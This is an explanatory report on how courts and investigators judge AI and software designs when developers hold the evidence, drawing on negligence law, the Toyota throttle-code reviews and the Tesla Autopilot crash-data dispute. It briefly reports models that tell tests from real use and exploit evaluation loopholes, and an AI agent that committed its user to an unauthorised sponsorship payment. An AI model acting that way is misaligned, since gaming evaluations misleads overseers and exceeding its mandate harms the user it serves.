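# How courts, regulators and investigators can judge an AI design when the developer holds the expertise

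## What judging an AI design requires and who holds the evidence

When a product injures someone, a court, regulator or accident investigator may have to decide whether its maker designed it with reasonable care. For artificial intelligence (AI), that decision depends unusually heavily on the maker. The company that trained a model holds the training data, the pre-release test results and the record of options its engineers rejected. It also employs many of the people who could explain this evidence. Courts and investigators have handled similar difficulties with mixed success in cases involving cars, drugs, medical devices and aircraft.

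In 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using email and other tools, to get him a speaking slot or at least some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent wrote to people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a Stanford paper on liability for such agents, retells the story from a *New York Times* report.

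Suppose he had sued the company that built the agent. His message history would show what the agent did, but not the facts needed to judge whether its design was reasonable. The company has those facts, which include how often the agent had made unauthorised commitments in testing, whether an engineer had proposed a confirmation step before any payment, what that step would have cost, and who decided to ship without it.

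### The tests a court applies

Negligence is failure to take the care a reasonable person or company would take in the same position. The standard is objective, so a sincere belief that all was well is no defence. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) discusses *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case about a haystack. Neighbours repeatedly warned the owner that it might catch fire, but he disagreed. When it did, he was held liable for the damage to nearby buildings. The neighbours presumably knew as much about hay as he did, which made the court's job easy. An AI developer's nearest equivalent to those neighbours is its competitors, who also have secrets to protect.

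The best-known account of how much care is enough comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeals court's decision about a barge called the *Anna C*. She broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, struck a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank with her cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat. Nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because the man in charge of her had left 21 hours before she broke away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips the precaution is negligent when

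B < P × L.

Hand put no figures into his formula, and anyone who knew the harbour could check his reasoning. He considered the wartime bustle, the short January days and the tugs constantly shifting barges in and out, and concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

For an AI product, the same calculation needs numbers that outsiders lack. In a hypothetical case, a safeguard costs a developer 4 million dollars a year, and each harm it is meant to prevent costs 5 million. If the safeguard would prevent four harms a year, omitting it saves the company 4 million but costs other people 20 million, so the omission is unreasonable. If the company's internal tests instead show that the safeguard would prevent only one harm every two years, the expected saving is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 million, less than the safeguard costs, and the omission is reasonable. The break-even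 point is 0.8 harms a year. The injured person's account may be the same on either side of that point, so the verdict depends on the company's test results.

Each of the three inputs sits largely in the developer's files:

- **B** includes engineering time, the computing cost of extra checks, and the usefulness lost when a safeguard blocks harmless requests. Companies measure that last item in their own experiments.
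- **P** comes from evaluations, meaning structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and later from records of real use. A claimant cannot read it off the accident, since one injury is compatible with a rate of one in a thousand conversations or one in a billion.
- **L** looks like the exception, because claimants know their own injuries. But the sum covers every harm the safeguard would have prevented, and the complaints of other users go to the company.

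Negligence concerns the company's conduct, but a claimant can also allege that the product itself has a design defect, meaning a flaw present in every unit rather than a mistake in making one. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces how American courts arrived at the present rules. In the mid-twentieth century they began to hold makers liable for defective mass-produced goods, such as a soda bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack, even when the maker had taken all reasonable care. The courts stopped requiring proof of fault partly because injured people could not prove what had gone wrong inside a factory. Justice Roger Traynor described manufacturing processes as "frequently valuable secrets".

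That answer worked better for cracked bottles than for designs. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test is attractive because a jury can apply it with almost no inside evidence, but it works badly where ordinary people have no settled expectations. Few people could say, for example, how often an AI agent ought to overspend. As Sharkey recounts, most courts moved to the risk-utility test for design claims. They now consider whether a design's dangers outweigh its benefits given the available alternatives, which brings back much of Hand's weighing.

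Many US courts make the weighing harder for claimants by also expecting them to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practicable safer design that the maker could have used. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* of 1998, an influential but non-binding summary of product law, made this the central test, though Sharkey says that its demanding version has not spread widely. For a car, the alternative might be a different fuel tank, while for an AI model it might be a different mix of training data, a filter on the model's answers, or a confirmation step like the one Heyneman's agent seems to have lacked. A claimant can describe a confirmation step from outside the company. But showing that different training would have removed the danger without spoiling the product usually means training and testing a model, an experiment the company may already have run.

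Even the line between design defects and manufacturing defects is unsettled for AI. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that courts should class inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, the category in which fault matters least. Claimants would then not have to compare the design with alternatives, but someone would still need access to the data to judge it inadequate.

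A developer facing any of these tests will often argue that it followed industry practice. The leading case on that defence is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's opinions. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a sheltered anchorage in fair weather, then met a gale off New Jersey, where two barges sank. The tugs had no working radio sets, so they missed a forecast that would have sent them into shelter. Only one line on that coast supplied its tugs with radios. Hand still held the tugs liable, because an adequate set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a new device. "Courts must in the end say what is required," he wrote. Industry custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, and often persuasive, but it is never conclusive.

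Courts treat written technical standards similarly. In the reported decisions that Hurwitz and Lu surveyed, a fairly small set by their own account, compliance with a standard almost never settled a case, and non-compliance rarely did so by itself. They describe AI as being in a "pre-standard" phase. Frameworks exist, including one for AI risk management from the US standards institute NIST, but courts have adopted few of them. Common practice could still help a court by showing which precautions are feasible. However, it is harder to discover than whether a tug carried a radio, because many AI safeguards are in training runs and internal procedures that customers don't see.

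### Courts, regulators and incident boards

Courts, regulators and incident boards may all examine a design, but for different purposes. A court assigns liability for a particular harm between the parties before it, after the harm has happened. A regulator enforces rules and can act before anyone is hurt, as the US Food and Drug Administration does when it reviews a drug company's trials before the drug is sold. An incident board, such as those that investigate air crashes, looks for causes to prevent the accident from happening again, and leaves blame to others. A court can find for a claimant without learning exactly why a machine failed, provided the evidence shows that a reasonable company would have built it differently, but an incident board still has to look for the cause.

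Sharkey wants regulation and liability together for AI, as with drugs. The regulator sees what the maker knew at approval. Lawsuits then give the maker a reason to keep testing, and the information they uncover can inform the rules. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that courts applying general law case by case do better than regulators, because lawmakers cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing information that good technical rules require, and agencies without expertise end up taking guidance from the industry they oversee. His worry about agencies relying on industry expertise seems right, but it applies to judges too, who have smaller technical staffs than agencies. Courts do, however, decide narrower questions and have a strong power to compel answers to them.

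Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records and answer questions under oath. It is broadest in the United States. Companies commonly ask the court for a protective order, which limits who may see or copy their confidential material. If a party has lost, destroyed or withheld evidence, the judge may allow an adverse inference, which is an assumption that the evidence would have hurt that party.

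Even with discovery, the claimant still has the burden of proof. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not, and if the evidence is evenly balanced or absent, the defendant wins. New European Union rules shift some of this burden to the maker. An American claimant also normally has to set out a plausible case before discovery begins, using whatever information is available outside the company.

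Someone also has to interpret the files. Judges must exclude expert testimony that does not rest on reliable methods, a duty called expert gatekeeping and known in US federal courts by the case name *Daubert*. Hurwitz and Lu expect that many disputes over AI standards will in practice be disputes about experts and their methods. An expert who has never had access to the model can easily be accused of guesswork, and specialists with no stake in either side are scarce.

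### Which records matter

An AI system's training records are the data, code, settings, logs and written decisions that show how its developer trained it. These records and those from testing, launch and use are relevant to different parts of a claim.

| Record | What it can help to prove |
|---|---|
| Training data, with the company's filters | Whether the model learned from dangerous or inadequate material, and what the company chose to leave in |
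| Post-training choices: the examples, ratings and rewards that shape behaviour after the initial training | Which behaviour the company aimed for, and what it gave up to get it |
| Evaluations | How often the failure appeared in tests, and when the company learned of it |
| Rejected alternatives | That a safer design was practicable, and what it would have cost |
| Launch decisions | Who accepted the risk, on what evidence and under what time pressure |
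| Usage logs | What happened to this claimant, and to how many others |
| Weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Whether the same version fails again, and whether a changed design stops it |

A model's weights are among a developer's most closely guarded assets. They are billions of numbers with no explanation attached, so an expert learns from them by running the model. With the weights, the settings and the standing instructions that the company gave the model, an expert can repeat a conversation a thousand times and count the failures. A single rerun proves little, because most systems choose their words partly at random and may answer differently the next time. An email about a failed evaluation may be better evidence of what the company knew than the model itself.

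Anyone with an account can collect a model's outputs, but outputs alone support only limited conclusions. They can show that a model is capable of giving a harmful answer, but not how often it does so in ordinary use, and they may come from a later version than the one that caused the harm. An outsider also cannot tell from an answer whether the fault lay in the data, the post-training or the standing instructions, let alone whether the company foresaw it.

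Internal test results also have weaknesses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed. In the invented example above, the finding of one preventable harm every two years would excuse the developer. If the model behaved better in the test than it does with customers, the company would have reported that figure in good faith, but it would be wrong. A court would need someone able to question how the company obtained it.

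Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, though outsiders tend to assume they can. Nobody writes the rule that leads to a given sentence; training adjusts the weights until the model's answers improve on average. Yao describes reading a network's inner workings as an open research problem that cannot meet the standard required of evidence in a lawsuit. An engineer who testifies that the developer doesn't know why a model did something may therefore be telling the truth.

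This gap matters less for judging a design than for proving causation. To judge a design, the court needs to know how often it fails, what else the company could have built and what the company knew at the time. These are questions about measurements and human decisions, which companies tend to record. Causation is harder because the claimant must link the missing safeguard to one specific injury. Even there, Herbosch sees nothing wholly new. Courts have found ways to decide medical malpractice cases in which nobody can say for certain whether proper treatment would have saved the patient.

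### How far the expertise is concentrated

People outside the companies have few means to check any of this. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that industry now produces over 90% of notable AI models. The computing power behind them has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or roughly 36-fold over three years. That growth makes it hard for a university laboratory to retrain a leading model to test whether a safer design would have worked.

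Developers are also disclosing less. Stanford HAI finds that the most capable systems are the least transparent. UNU, the United Nations University, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now release several of the most resource-intensive models without disclosing their training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration. Fudan University reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a measure of how much developers disclose, has fallen from 58 to 40. A claimant now needs a court order to get some facts that developers used to publish in technical papers.

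Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a set of notes on the Stanford survey, reports that the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that the new graduates went into academia rather than industry, reversing the earlier pattern. If that lasts, courts will have more independent specialists to call on, but the change will not quickly supply people who have helped train and release a leading model. Industry makes nine in ten notable models, so most people with that experience work or have worked for a developer, and former employees may owe a duty of confidence.

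### Proposals for a standard of care

Some scholars would change what a court has to find out, and the simplest such change is to treat the system like a person. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) urges researchers to make reasonable human behaviour in the same domain an explicit target for models. A court that borrowed this standard could work from a transcript, and jurors already know how a reasonable adviser or driver behaves. But a verdict on the system's behaviour would not settle whether the company was careful, because even a careful company can build a system that occasionally behaves badly.

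In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) argues that the human benchmark is too low, since AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. Comparing AI only with other AI often fails too, because there are too few systems to compare. He proposes treating an AI as negligent if its injury rate exceeds the combined rate for all humans and AIs doing the same thing, a standard that automatically becomes stricter as machines improve. Suppose human drivers cover 900 million miles with 2 injuries per million, and AI drivers cover 100 million miles with 1 per million. Together they cause 1,900 injuries in a billion miles, or 1.9 per million, so an AI with a rate of 1.6 passes. If AI drivers later cover half the miles and each group's injury rate stays the same, the combined rate falls to 1.5 and the same AI fails.

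An advantage of this test is that no one has to open a training file to apply it, but it does need complete counts of injuries and of use. For cars, police and insurers hold part of that information. For a chatbot, the developer holds nearly all of the usage figures, and it is unclear which human activity is "the same thing" as months of conversation with an artificial companion. The test also allows some bad decisions. A company whose product does better than the combined rate could leave out the 4-million-dollar safeguard that prevents 20 million dollars of harm, and the product would not be negligent under Diamantis's rule.

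Yao takes another route with what he calls the "Reasonable Agent" standard. He would have courts ask whether a developer built four features into an agent:

- a confirmation step before any action that is irreversible, costly, legally binding or likely to affect third parties
- a display of sources and uncertainty wherever a user may rely on the agent's advice
- periodic checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal
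- tamper-evident logs of instructions, actions and approvals

A court can verify design features from the interface, the code and the logs. Yao argues that judging whether an AI's outputs were reasonable takes machine-learning expertise that most judges and juries lack, while whether a feature is present is a question of system design. If the logs are missing or selective, he would let the court draw an adverse inference or shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled them. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, also work from observable traits and treat a system's safety architecture as a proxy for the care its makers took. They also use its goal-directedness as a proxy for intent and its predictive processing as a proxy for foresight, and a court would probably need an expert to assess either trait.

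Of the proposals that judge the design, Yao's needs the least inside knowledge. If Heyneman's agent could commit him to a five-figure payment without asking, it fails, and nobody has to read a training record to establish that. But a feature can be present and useless. Yao concedes that users may get used to confirmation prompts and click through them, that displays of uncertainty may overload people instead of informing them, and that nobody has yet tested the standard against real court outcomes. A company could satisfy the list with a prompt that its own data show almost everyone ignores, and outsiders could learn this only from those data. The standard also still requires some weighing, because Yao asks for checks on the agent's course in proportion to the foreseeable risk. A developer can therefore dispute what it could have foreseen, and the evidence on that point is in its evaluations.

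## Outside experts read Toyota's source code

Two groups of outside experts have read the source code that controlled the throttle of the 2005 Toyota Camry. NASA engineers read it for a regulator in 2010 and found nothing that would make the car accelerate by itself. Experts for people suing Toyota began reading it in 2012 and told a jury that it contained faults that could cause this. The second group had much more time and checked several things that NASA had accepted from Toyota without checking.

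### The complaints

Starting with the 2002 model year, Toyota replaced the mechanical linkage between the Camry's accelerator pedal and its throttle, the valve that controls how much air reaches the engine. In the new system, a sensor measures the pedal's position, a computer calculates how far to open the throttle, and a motor moves it.

NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) counts 9,698 reports of cars accelerating on their own among the 426,911 complaints that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, received between 2000 and 2010. Toyotas accounted for 3,054 of them. Toyota recalled cars for floor mats and sticking pedals, but many of the people suing said these problems did not explain every case (Claims Journal, 2013).

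The complaint figures could not show whether the electronic throttle was at fault. Complaints rose after news coverage, and NASA found no consistent rise when models switched to the electronic throttle. Some drivers also press the wrong pedal without realising it. The National Academies describe how NHTSA sorts complaints by characteristics it associates with this mistake.

### NASA's four months with the code

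At the request of Congress, NHTSA brought in NASA. The study took 30 engineers ten months, according to Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software*, but the software part ran only from mid-April to mid-August 2010. The software appendix, NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, describes how the team worked. The team read the code in offices Toyota controlled, on computers Toyota supplied, and agreed not to take code or design documents away. Toyota's engineers met the team several times a day and each evening passed its questions to colleagues in Japan, who could work on them overnight. Toyota also flew in specialists, most of whom stayed for a week or two.

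The team examined more than 280,000 lines of code. Three programs searched it for likely mistakes without running it. Another, called Spin, explored every possible sequence of events in simplified models of the parts most likely to open the throttle. The engineers also built simulations of the throttle software and checked them against real cars.

The team ran out of time for some of this work. They didn't start building a version of the full code to run on their own test system until mid-July, and they had only intermediate results when the study ended. They also found three places where the code used recursion, in which a function calls itself, sometimes through a chain of other functions. Recursion can use up memory in ways that are hard to predict, and the team traced only one of the three cases.

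NASA looked for a software failure in which the main processor would open the throttle without input from the driver, keep the engine running normally and leave no fault code. It found no path in the code to such a failure, but wrote in its report that this absence of proof "does not vindicate the system". When the government released the study in February 2011, the U.S. Department of Transportation quoted a NASA engineer as saying there was "no evidence" that electronics had caused large unintended accelerations. The engineer's statement was accurate but sounds more reassuring than the report. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a firm critical of Toyota, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how the agencies had reached their conclusions.

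### A guarded room in Maryland

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in her 2005 Camry when, by her account, she lost control of the throttle. The brakes did not stop the car, so she pulled the parking brake. The Camry left a 150-foot skid mark from one rear tyre and a 25-foot mark from the other, crossed the road at the bottom of the ramp and hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Bookout spent five months recovering.

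Michael Barr, a specialist in the software built into machines, led the review for the people suing Toyota. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) says he had a team of seven engineers from January 2012 and wrote a report of more than 800 pages. According to his trial slides, the time spent with the code was about 18 months.

Companies strongly resist handing over source code. Barr's *Firmware Forensics* explains that the usual compromise is a protective order that admits only named, pre-approved experts to a locked room, often with a computer that has no network connection, printer or removable storage. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) describes the room Barr worked in as the size of a hotel room, with five cubicles. Guards made sure nobody wore a belt or watch or carried paper in or out.

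These rules let an expert search the code thoroughly, but they limit who can check the expert's work. Barr could not show a puzzling passage to a colleague whom the order did not cover. *Toyota's killer firmware* (Dunn, 2013) reports that, because of the secrecy rules, the jury heard about a crucial piece of software only as "Task X". Barr doubts that anyone can find his full report outside the court system. Toyota's experts could answer him, but an independent engineer who doubts a finding cannot repeat the analysis.

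Barr advises lawyers to ask for a company's list of known software faults as well as its code, because the list may be more useful. He told the jury that Toyota had no bug-tracking system.

His team went further than NASA's in several ways. It examined the operating system, ran parts of the code in a simulator and tested its theories on real Camrys. Barr, in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides he showed the jury, also says that NASA had worked from wrong or missing information:

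| Point | What NASA had | What Barr's team reported |
|---|---|---|
| Memory hardware that detects and repairs flipped bits | An assurance from Toyota that the main processor had it | The 2005 Camry lacked it |
| Backup copies of critical values | A belief that the software always kept them | None for the throttle command or the operating system's key records |
| Stack, the memory that holds work in progress | A figure of 41% in use | 94% in use, before counting recursion |
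| Code for the second chip, which monitors the main processor | Nothing | The full code, from the supplier, Denso |

The stack figure shows how a company's engineers can be helpful and still pass on a wrong number. Toyota had used a tool that put maximum stack use at 1,688 bytes out of 4,096. According to Barr, Toyota's analysis missed about 350 functions and the operating system's own stack use. NASA knew that the tool could not handle recursion but did not independently calculate the total.

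### How one stopped task could hold the throttle open

The main processor ran 24 programs, called tasks, at the same time. Barr's theory of the crash concerned Task X, which did several jobs, and it went like this:

1. Task X normally reads the pedal, works out a throttle command and stores it as a number in memory. A separate task reads that number and moves the throttle.
2. The operating system uses single bits in memory to keep track of which tasks should run. A hardware glitch or software bug flips one of them, and Task X stops.
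3. The stored number stays where it is. The motor task keeps obeying it, so the pedal no longer has any effect.
4. Most of the software's protections against a runaway throttle are inside Task X, so they stop too.
5. A watchdog timer should restart the processor when software stops working. In the Camry, a routine driven by the clock keeps resetting the timer even though Task X has stopped.

The monitor chip provided one remaining defence. If the driver pressed or released the brake after Task X stopped, the chip could detect a mismatch and cut the engine. But if the driver's foot was already on the brake when the task stopped, the chip would not act until the driver lifted it off completely, which most people would be very unlikely to do in a runaway car. In one vehicle test with the cruise control set at 68 mph, the car passed 90 mph after the task stopped, and no protection acted for 30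 seconds.

Barr also described a safer design, in which the monitor chip would restart the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. He put the cost at $0.00 per car, because the chip already had the necessary inputs and spare capacity. That figure leaves out the cost of writing and testing the change, but this would be small when spread over millions of cars, so B in Hand's formula would still be close to zero. He said Toyota's 2005 Prius already had a better watchdog, which made it hard to argue that the technology was unavailable.

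### The verdict and the settlements

On 24 October 2013 the jury found against Toyota and awarded $1.5 million for each of the two women. On Bookout's claims, the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* records that the jury found for her on product liability and for Toyota on deceit. The jury also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" for her rights, which allowed punitive damages. Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum before the jury could set them.

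It was the first unintended acceleration case Toyota had lost in court. Barr says no earlier jury had heard about software defects. He also credits his team's first reports, from summer 2012, with leading to two settlements. One was with owners over the lost value of their cars, which Claims Journal puts at about $1.6 billion. The other was a confidential settlement of the first injury case due for trial in federal court. Both sides may have had other reasons to settle, but access to the code clearly changed what claimants could argue.

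### What Barr did not prove

On the verdict form, jurors had only to choose which side should win the product liability claim, not to say which fault, if any, had occurred. Barr wrote afterwards that the jury had found that software defects directly caused the crash, but the jurors had other evidence to rely on. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Graham Esdale, said that the verdict rested partly on the skid marks, because they showed that Bookout was braking. In his slides, Barr also cited photographs that showed no trapped pedal, inspections that found no mechanical fault, and an estimate that the car would have stopped sooner with its throttle closed.

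Nobody showed that Task X had stopped in Bookout's car. Barr told the jury that he could not identify the specific defect with complete certainty, because restarting the car erases the evidence. He thought it more likely than not that Task X had stopped, which meets the standard of proof in a civil case. Lost vehicle data would matter again in the Tesla Autopilot trial.

His account requires that Bookout's foot was on the brake when the task stopped and that she did not fully lift it afterwards, which is plausible on an exit ramp. But a driver who is braking has normally released the accelerator, so the last throttle command would probably have been small. For the throttle to open wide, the same memory fault would probably also have had to change the stored command. Barr said that one event could both stop the task and change the command. That establishes a possible mechanism, but not how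 often it happens on the road, and NASA had found no Toyota that would reproduce a large throttle opening naturally.

Toyota's expert replied that the system had several layers of protection and that the monitor chip's brake check was designed to be one of them. Barr answered that no sensible designer would require a frightened driver to take her foot off the brake. Ishii, a Toyota witness, said under questioning before the trial that all software has bugs, so the issue is whether a particular bug is important. Toyota's replies come from Barr's slides, and he may not have summarized the opposing side fairly.

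Ishii's point is somewhat persuasive against the plaintiffs' use of coding standards, mainly MISRA-C, a voluntary set of rules for car software. NASA found 7,134 violations when it checked 35 of the rules, and Barr found 81,514 when he checked the full 2004 edition. But all but 97 of NASA's violations concerned three rules about macros, a kind of programmer's shorthand. Philip Koopman, the plaintiffs' other software expert, testified that there is typically one major bug for every 30 violations. At that rate, Barr's count implies about 2,700 major bugs, which is hard to believe of a car that millions of people drove without trouble. One of NASA's scanning tools gave 0.74 warnings per thousand lines, a level that NASA associates with well-managed development. The gaps in the protections around Task X are much better evidence of a bad design than the violation totals.

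### Reading code and testing a model

Barr could find those gaps because people had written each line of the code for a purpose. He could follow the throttle command from one task to the next and see that nothing protected it. He used written standards to decide where to look, even if they proved less than the plaintiffs claimed.

An expert can inspect the ordinary code in an AI product in the same way. That code controls whether an agent asks for confirmation before a payment, which answers a filter blocks and what the system logs. But no engineering standard specifies what any of the model's weights should be, so to judge those the expert has to rely on running the model.

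Testing alone is a poor way to find rare failures. Toyota reported 35 million miles of system testing, but NASA put reports of unintended acceleration at about one per 1.4 billion miles, so that much testing would be expected to produce only 0.025 events (35 million ÷ 1.4 billion). Barr instead read the code, picked out a weak point and tested what happened when it failed. Someone inspecting an AI model usually has no comparable guide to where to test. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the inspector can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in a million conversations therefore takes about three million failure-free trials that resemble real use.

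That requires much more computing power than NASA used. Its largest machine at Toyota's offices had 32 gigabytes of memory, while a model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs 200 gigabytes just to load. An inspection order would have to specify who supplies the hardware and whether the developer may watch the tests. NASA encrypted its tools and intermediate results because it was working on Toyota's computers, and someone inspecting an AI model would have similar reasons to keep test questions private.

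Even with a precise failure rate, a court would not know what the developer should have done differently. Barr could point to a check missing from the monitor chip. For a model, the nearest equivalent may be a choice of training data or a reward that encouraged the wrong behaviour, so the inspector also needs the training records. Access to such records is in dispute in the lawsuits against OpenAI. An inspector in a locked room with a few workstations also could not retrain part of the model to test an alternative.

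## The missing crash data in the Tesla Autopilot trial

Bookout's Camry kept no lasting record of whether Task X had stopped, but newer cars record much more. In 2019 a Tesla Model S hit a parked car in Florida and sent Tesla a detailed record of the crash within minutes. Tesla told the plaintiffs it had no such file, but they got it from the wrecked car's computer five and a half years after the crash.

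### The crash at Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home along Card Sound Road, a poorly lit two-lane road, using Autopilot, a Tesla system that keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over. The cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on roads like this one, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was travelling at 62. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on the phone trying to book a flight when he dropped the phone and bent to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with severe injuries.

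McGee told the emergency operator "I wasn't looking", according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). He also acknowledged that a driver watching the road could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away. He settled with Benavides Leon's family and Angulo, who also sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot's design had encouraged him to stop paying attention.

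### The claims that went to trial

Tesla asked for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a claim before trial because no reasonable jury could accept it. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let two claims go ahead, for design defect and failure to warn. She also let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant.

The design claim rested mainly on two complaints. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere. The plaintiffs also said Tesla did too little about inattentive drivers. After three warnings a driver got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive, but the driver could clear it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months and took 2.5 minutes on average to reset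 the system. On the fatal drive he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

The plaintiffs could describe safer designs without knowing much about Tesla's engineering. General Motors already limited Super Cruise to suitable roads, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, had recommended such limits in 2017. The plaintiffs' forensic engineer, Alan Moore, proposed locking inattentive drivers out of Autopilot for a week after a strikeout.

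Tesla replied that longer lockouts would have changed the timing of every later strikeout, so nobody could know whether a lockout would have been in effect on the day of the crash. It also attacked what Moore called an empirical study, which consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Bloom accepted much of this criticism but still let the jury hear Moore's opinion. She wrote that *Daubert* requires reliability, not certainty, and that an engineer may rely on experience. She added that Tesla had since adopted a seven-day lockout itself.

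McGee had not read the manual, which in Florida usually defeats a claim about inadequate warnings. Bloom let the claim continue because a jury could find that drivers were unlikely to see the warnings, which Tesla had put in an electronic manual on the touchscreen. The messages that appeared on the screen told drivers to pay attention but did not mention the risk of injury or death.

Bloom dismissed a claim that the car had a manufacturing defect. The plaintiffs had argued that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, much as Herbosch proposes for inadequate training data. She held that they had no evidence that McGee's Autopilot differed from the one Tesla had meant to build.

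### How the snapshot went missing

After a serious crash, a Tesla bundles its video, sensor readings and control data into one file, the "collision snapshot". *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that McGee's car uploaded its snapshot automatically, as was routine, and that Tesla's servers confirmed receipt. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, also as a routine step, marking the file for deletion without immediately erasing it.

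The police asked for the data within a month. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) quotes trial testimony from Corporal David Riso, the Florida Highway Patrol's investigator. Riso said a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and told him what to write in a letter instead. By Electrek's account, the lawyer worded the letter so that it did not ask for the snapshot, and Tesla sent call logs and a copy of the manual.

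In June 2019 Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. He testified that a technician there told him the data was corrupted. The technician swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla later withdrew that account because other evidence contradicted it. Moore said that switching the computer on could have started automatic processes, such as a software update, that put the snapshot at risk.

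The plaintiffs got the same answer in the lawsuit. They began asking for the crash data in May 2023, according to Bloom's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Tesla said it had searched its records using one identifier for the car's computer and another for the trip. It found video and diagnostic logs but no snapshot, and concluded the car had never sent one.

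In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Highway Patrol. They brought in a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, and that he objected because this could easily destroy evidence. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for access. That October he opened a forensic copy of the computer's memory on his laptop. Within minutes he found the crash data, which had been marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

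Tesla then admitted that it had held the snapshot all along. It called the failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy". The plaintiffs called the failure deliberate, and an Autopilot software manager testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. After reviewing the record, including the depositions, Bloom was not persuaded that Tesla had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it.

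### What the car had detected

The recovered data let the plaintiffs make a video of what the car's systems detected. It shows the car registering a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the Tahoe. The plaintiffs also said that separate log data would prove the radar had picked up the Tahoe from more than 350 feet. At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second, which gives these times to impact:

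| Distance | What it represents | Time left at 62 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | Clear view for an attentive driver | 11.0 seconds |
| 350 feet | Radar detection, according to the plaintiffs | 3.8 seconds |
| 170 feet | Vehicle detected in the video | 1.9 seconds |
| 116 feet | Pedestrian detected in the video | 1.3 seconds |

A car braking hard from that speed on a dry road stops in roughly 160 feet. If the car first detected the Tahoe at 170 feet, immediate automatic braking might just have avoided the collision, but a warning would have come too late for McGee to stop. At 350 feet, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have traveled 136 feet before braking and still had room to stop. The detection distance therefore affects which safeguard a reasonable designer should have included.

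The car gave no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes. Smith told the jury that the video helped Tesla because it showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said it showed that the car had failed to warn McGee.

Detecting an obstacle does not prove that a better braking system was available. Tesla said it had designed its emergency braking to respond to vehicles ahead in the same lane, and that there was no evidence any other car would have stopped for the side of a parked vehicle. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other main expert, could not tell whether the emergency braking had failed by itself or Autopilot had suppressed it.

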